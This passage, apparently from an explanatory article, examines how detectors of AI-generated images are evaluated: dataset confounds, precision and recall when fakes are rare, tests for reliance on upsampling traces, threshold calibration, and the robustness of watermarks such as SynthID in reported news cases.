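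Evaluators therefore need images whose origin they know without judging from the image itself, for example because they took the photographs or ran the generator themselves. But known labels aren't enough if the real and generated images also differ in some irrelevant way.

Pandey found such a difference in Chameleon, which many researchers use as a realistic test. Every real image is 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A rule based only on width would misclassify one of the 26,033 images. A detector given resized copies might still exploit the difference, as on GenImage. High scores on Chameleon, or on data where real and generated images differ in file format, are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

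The choice of real images can change which detector scores higher. Pandey compared a detector trained only on photographs and their autoencoder copies with one trained on 162,000 generated images. Synthbuster's photographs are much larger than its generated images, so Pandey matched their sizes either by shrinking the photographs or by cropping them at their original resolution. The first detector led by 4.4 points with the shrunken photographs and trailed by 9.7 points with the crops.

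### Missed fakes look like real images

An operator may learn of a false alarm when the photographer complains, but usually nobody complains about a fake that a detector accepts. When Corvi2023's recall collapsed on exchanged images, its precision fell only from 99.5 to 95.9 percent because it still rarely flagged real photographs. Nebioglu and colleagues point out that an operator who monitors only precision would never see the missed fakes.

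Precision falls further when fakes are rare, but we still can't infer the cause from it. Corvi2023's accuracy and recall imply a false positive rate of about 0.6 percent. The table compares three streams of 10,000 images at this recall and false positive rate.

| Situation | Generated images | Recall | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector works normally | 1,000 | 89.0% | 944 | 94% |
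| Detector loses its cue | 1,000 | 11.4% | 168 | 68% |
| Fakes become rarer | 122 | 89.0% | 168 | 65% |

The last two rows would look almost the same to an operator. Even a perfect check of every flagged image wouldn't show whether the detector was failing or there were fewer fakes. To find out, the operator would have to check images that the detector accepted, or regularly insert known fakes and count how many it catches.

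Other safety classifiers might fail unnoticed in the same way if people can't see the evidence they use. The pneumonia network shows that the problem isn't limited to image forensics. But the experiments on upsampling traces tested only image detectors, so they don't show how often other kinds of classifiers, such as those for harmful text, rely on hidden cues.

### Tests that would expose the dependence

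An evaluation can separate the upsampling trace from the image content by changing one at a time. The table lists tests that would reveal whether a detector relies on the trace, and the final column gives the expected result if it does.

| Test images | Error to measure | Result that suggests dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Images from generators absent from training | misses, separately for each generator | many misses where the decoder is unfamiliar |
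| Images from a known generator with a different decoder | misses | many more misses with similar content |
| Generated images after resizing, blurring or JPEG compression | misses | many more misses than on the untouched originals |
| Photographs after the same processing | false alarms | changes that follow the processing |
| Photographs after an autoencoder or JPEG AI | false alarms | far more than on equally blurred photographs |
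| Generated objects in an original background | misses | many more misses with the same object |

The comparison with blurred photographs needs some care, because an autoencoder both adds a trace and removes detail. Pandey matches the loss of detail using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel error. For each photograph $x$, he blurs a copy $\tilde{x}$ just enough that

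$$\mathrm{PSNR}(x,\tilde{x}) = \mathrm{PSNR}(x,R(x)).$$

The blurred copy and the autoencoder copy then differ from the original by the same average squared error. If a detector flags 60 percent of the autoencoder copies but only 10 percent of the blurred ones, blur can't be the main reason for the flags. Pandey designed these copies for training, but the same comparison would work as a test.

Evaluators also need to fix the threshold before they see the test images. Pandey sets it using only separate real photographs. For $n$ such photographs and a target false positive rate $\varepsilon$, the standard rule for this method sets the threshold at the score with rank

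$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

counting from the lowest. With 4,500 photographs and a target of 5 percent, this is the 4,276th score. The expected false positive rate on new photographs is then at most 5 percent, but only if they come from the same kind of source. It doesn't hold for JPEG AI files if the calibration photographs included none.

Reporting recall and the false positive rate separately shows whether a detector fails by missing fakes or by flagging photographs. Pandey also reports recall for the worst generator, since an average can hide complete failure on one. In his tests, a single resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, lowered the recall of his trained detectors by 19 to 27 points, while a detector based on broader image features lost at most 8.

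### Accidental traces and deliberate watermarks

Developers can also mark their generators' images on purpose. According to The Intercept (2026), Google's SynthID embeds invisible markers that Google's own tool can later detect. Meta's tool detects Content Seal, an invisible watermark in every picture from the company's Muse Image generator. Neither tool tests for the accidental traces of upsampling, so their successes and failures are not evidence about those traces.

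An advantage of a deliberate mark is that its designers know the pattern and can calculate how often it would appear by chance. Suppose a watermark contains 48 bits and its detector accepts any image in which at least 40 match. If an unmarked image produces random bits, it passes with a probability of about 1.7 in a million. Nobody can make a similar calculation for an upsampling trace, because other software produces similar patterns for unrelated reasons.

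Watermarks can also survive ordinary sharing. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in a viral picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, even after repeated screenshots. This single case doesn't show how often the mark survives.

For the Reuters article *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, Vyas and Davis (2026) made 40 pictures with Muse Image and checked them with Meta's watermark detector. It verified all the originals but failed on 55 percent of them after they were cropped to between a third and half of their size. Meta said that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. An upsampling pattern that repeats every eight pixels would survive such a crop, so an accidental trace can sometimes remain detectable after a watermark is lost.

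Google's tool has also given contradictory or disputed answers. When The Intercept asked the chatbot Gemini to check the same picture several times, Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI, but in the third test it said Google's AI had not made the picture. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes similar contradictions about a video, where the chatbot appeared to mix up results within one conversation. In these cases the fault may be in how the chatbot reports results rather than in the watermark.

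In October, Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. "Made or edited" covers both invented scenes and real photographs retouched with AI, so even a correctly detected watermark may not show whether the event happened. The absence of that watermark doesn't show this either, because images from other companies' generators may never have had it.
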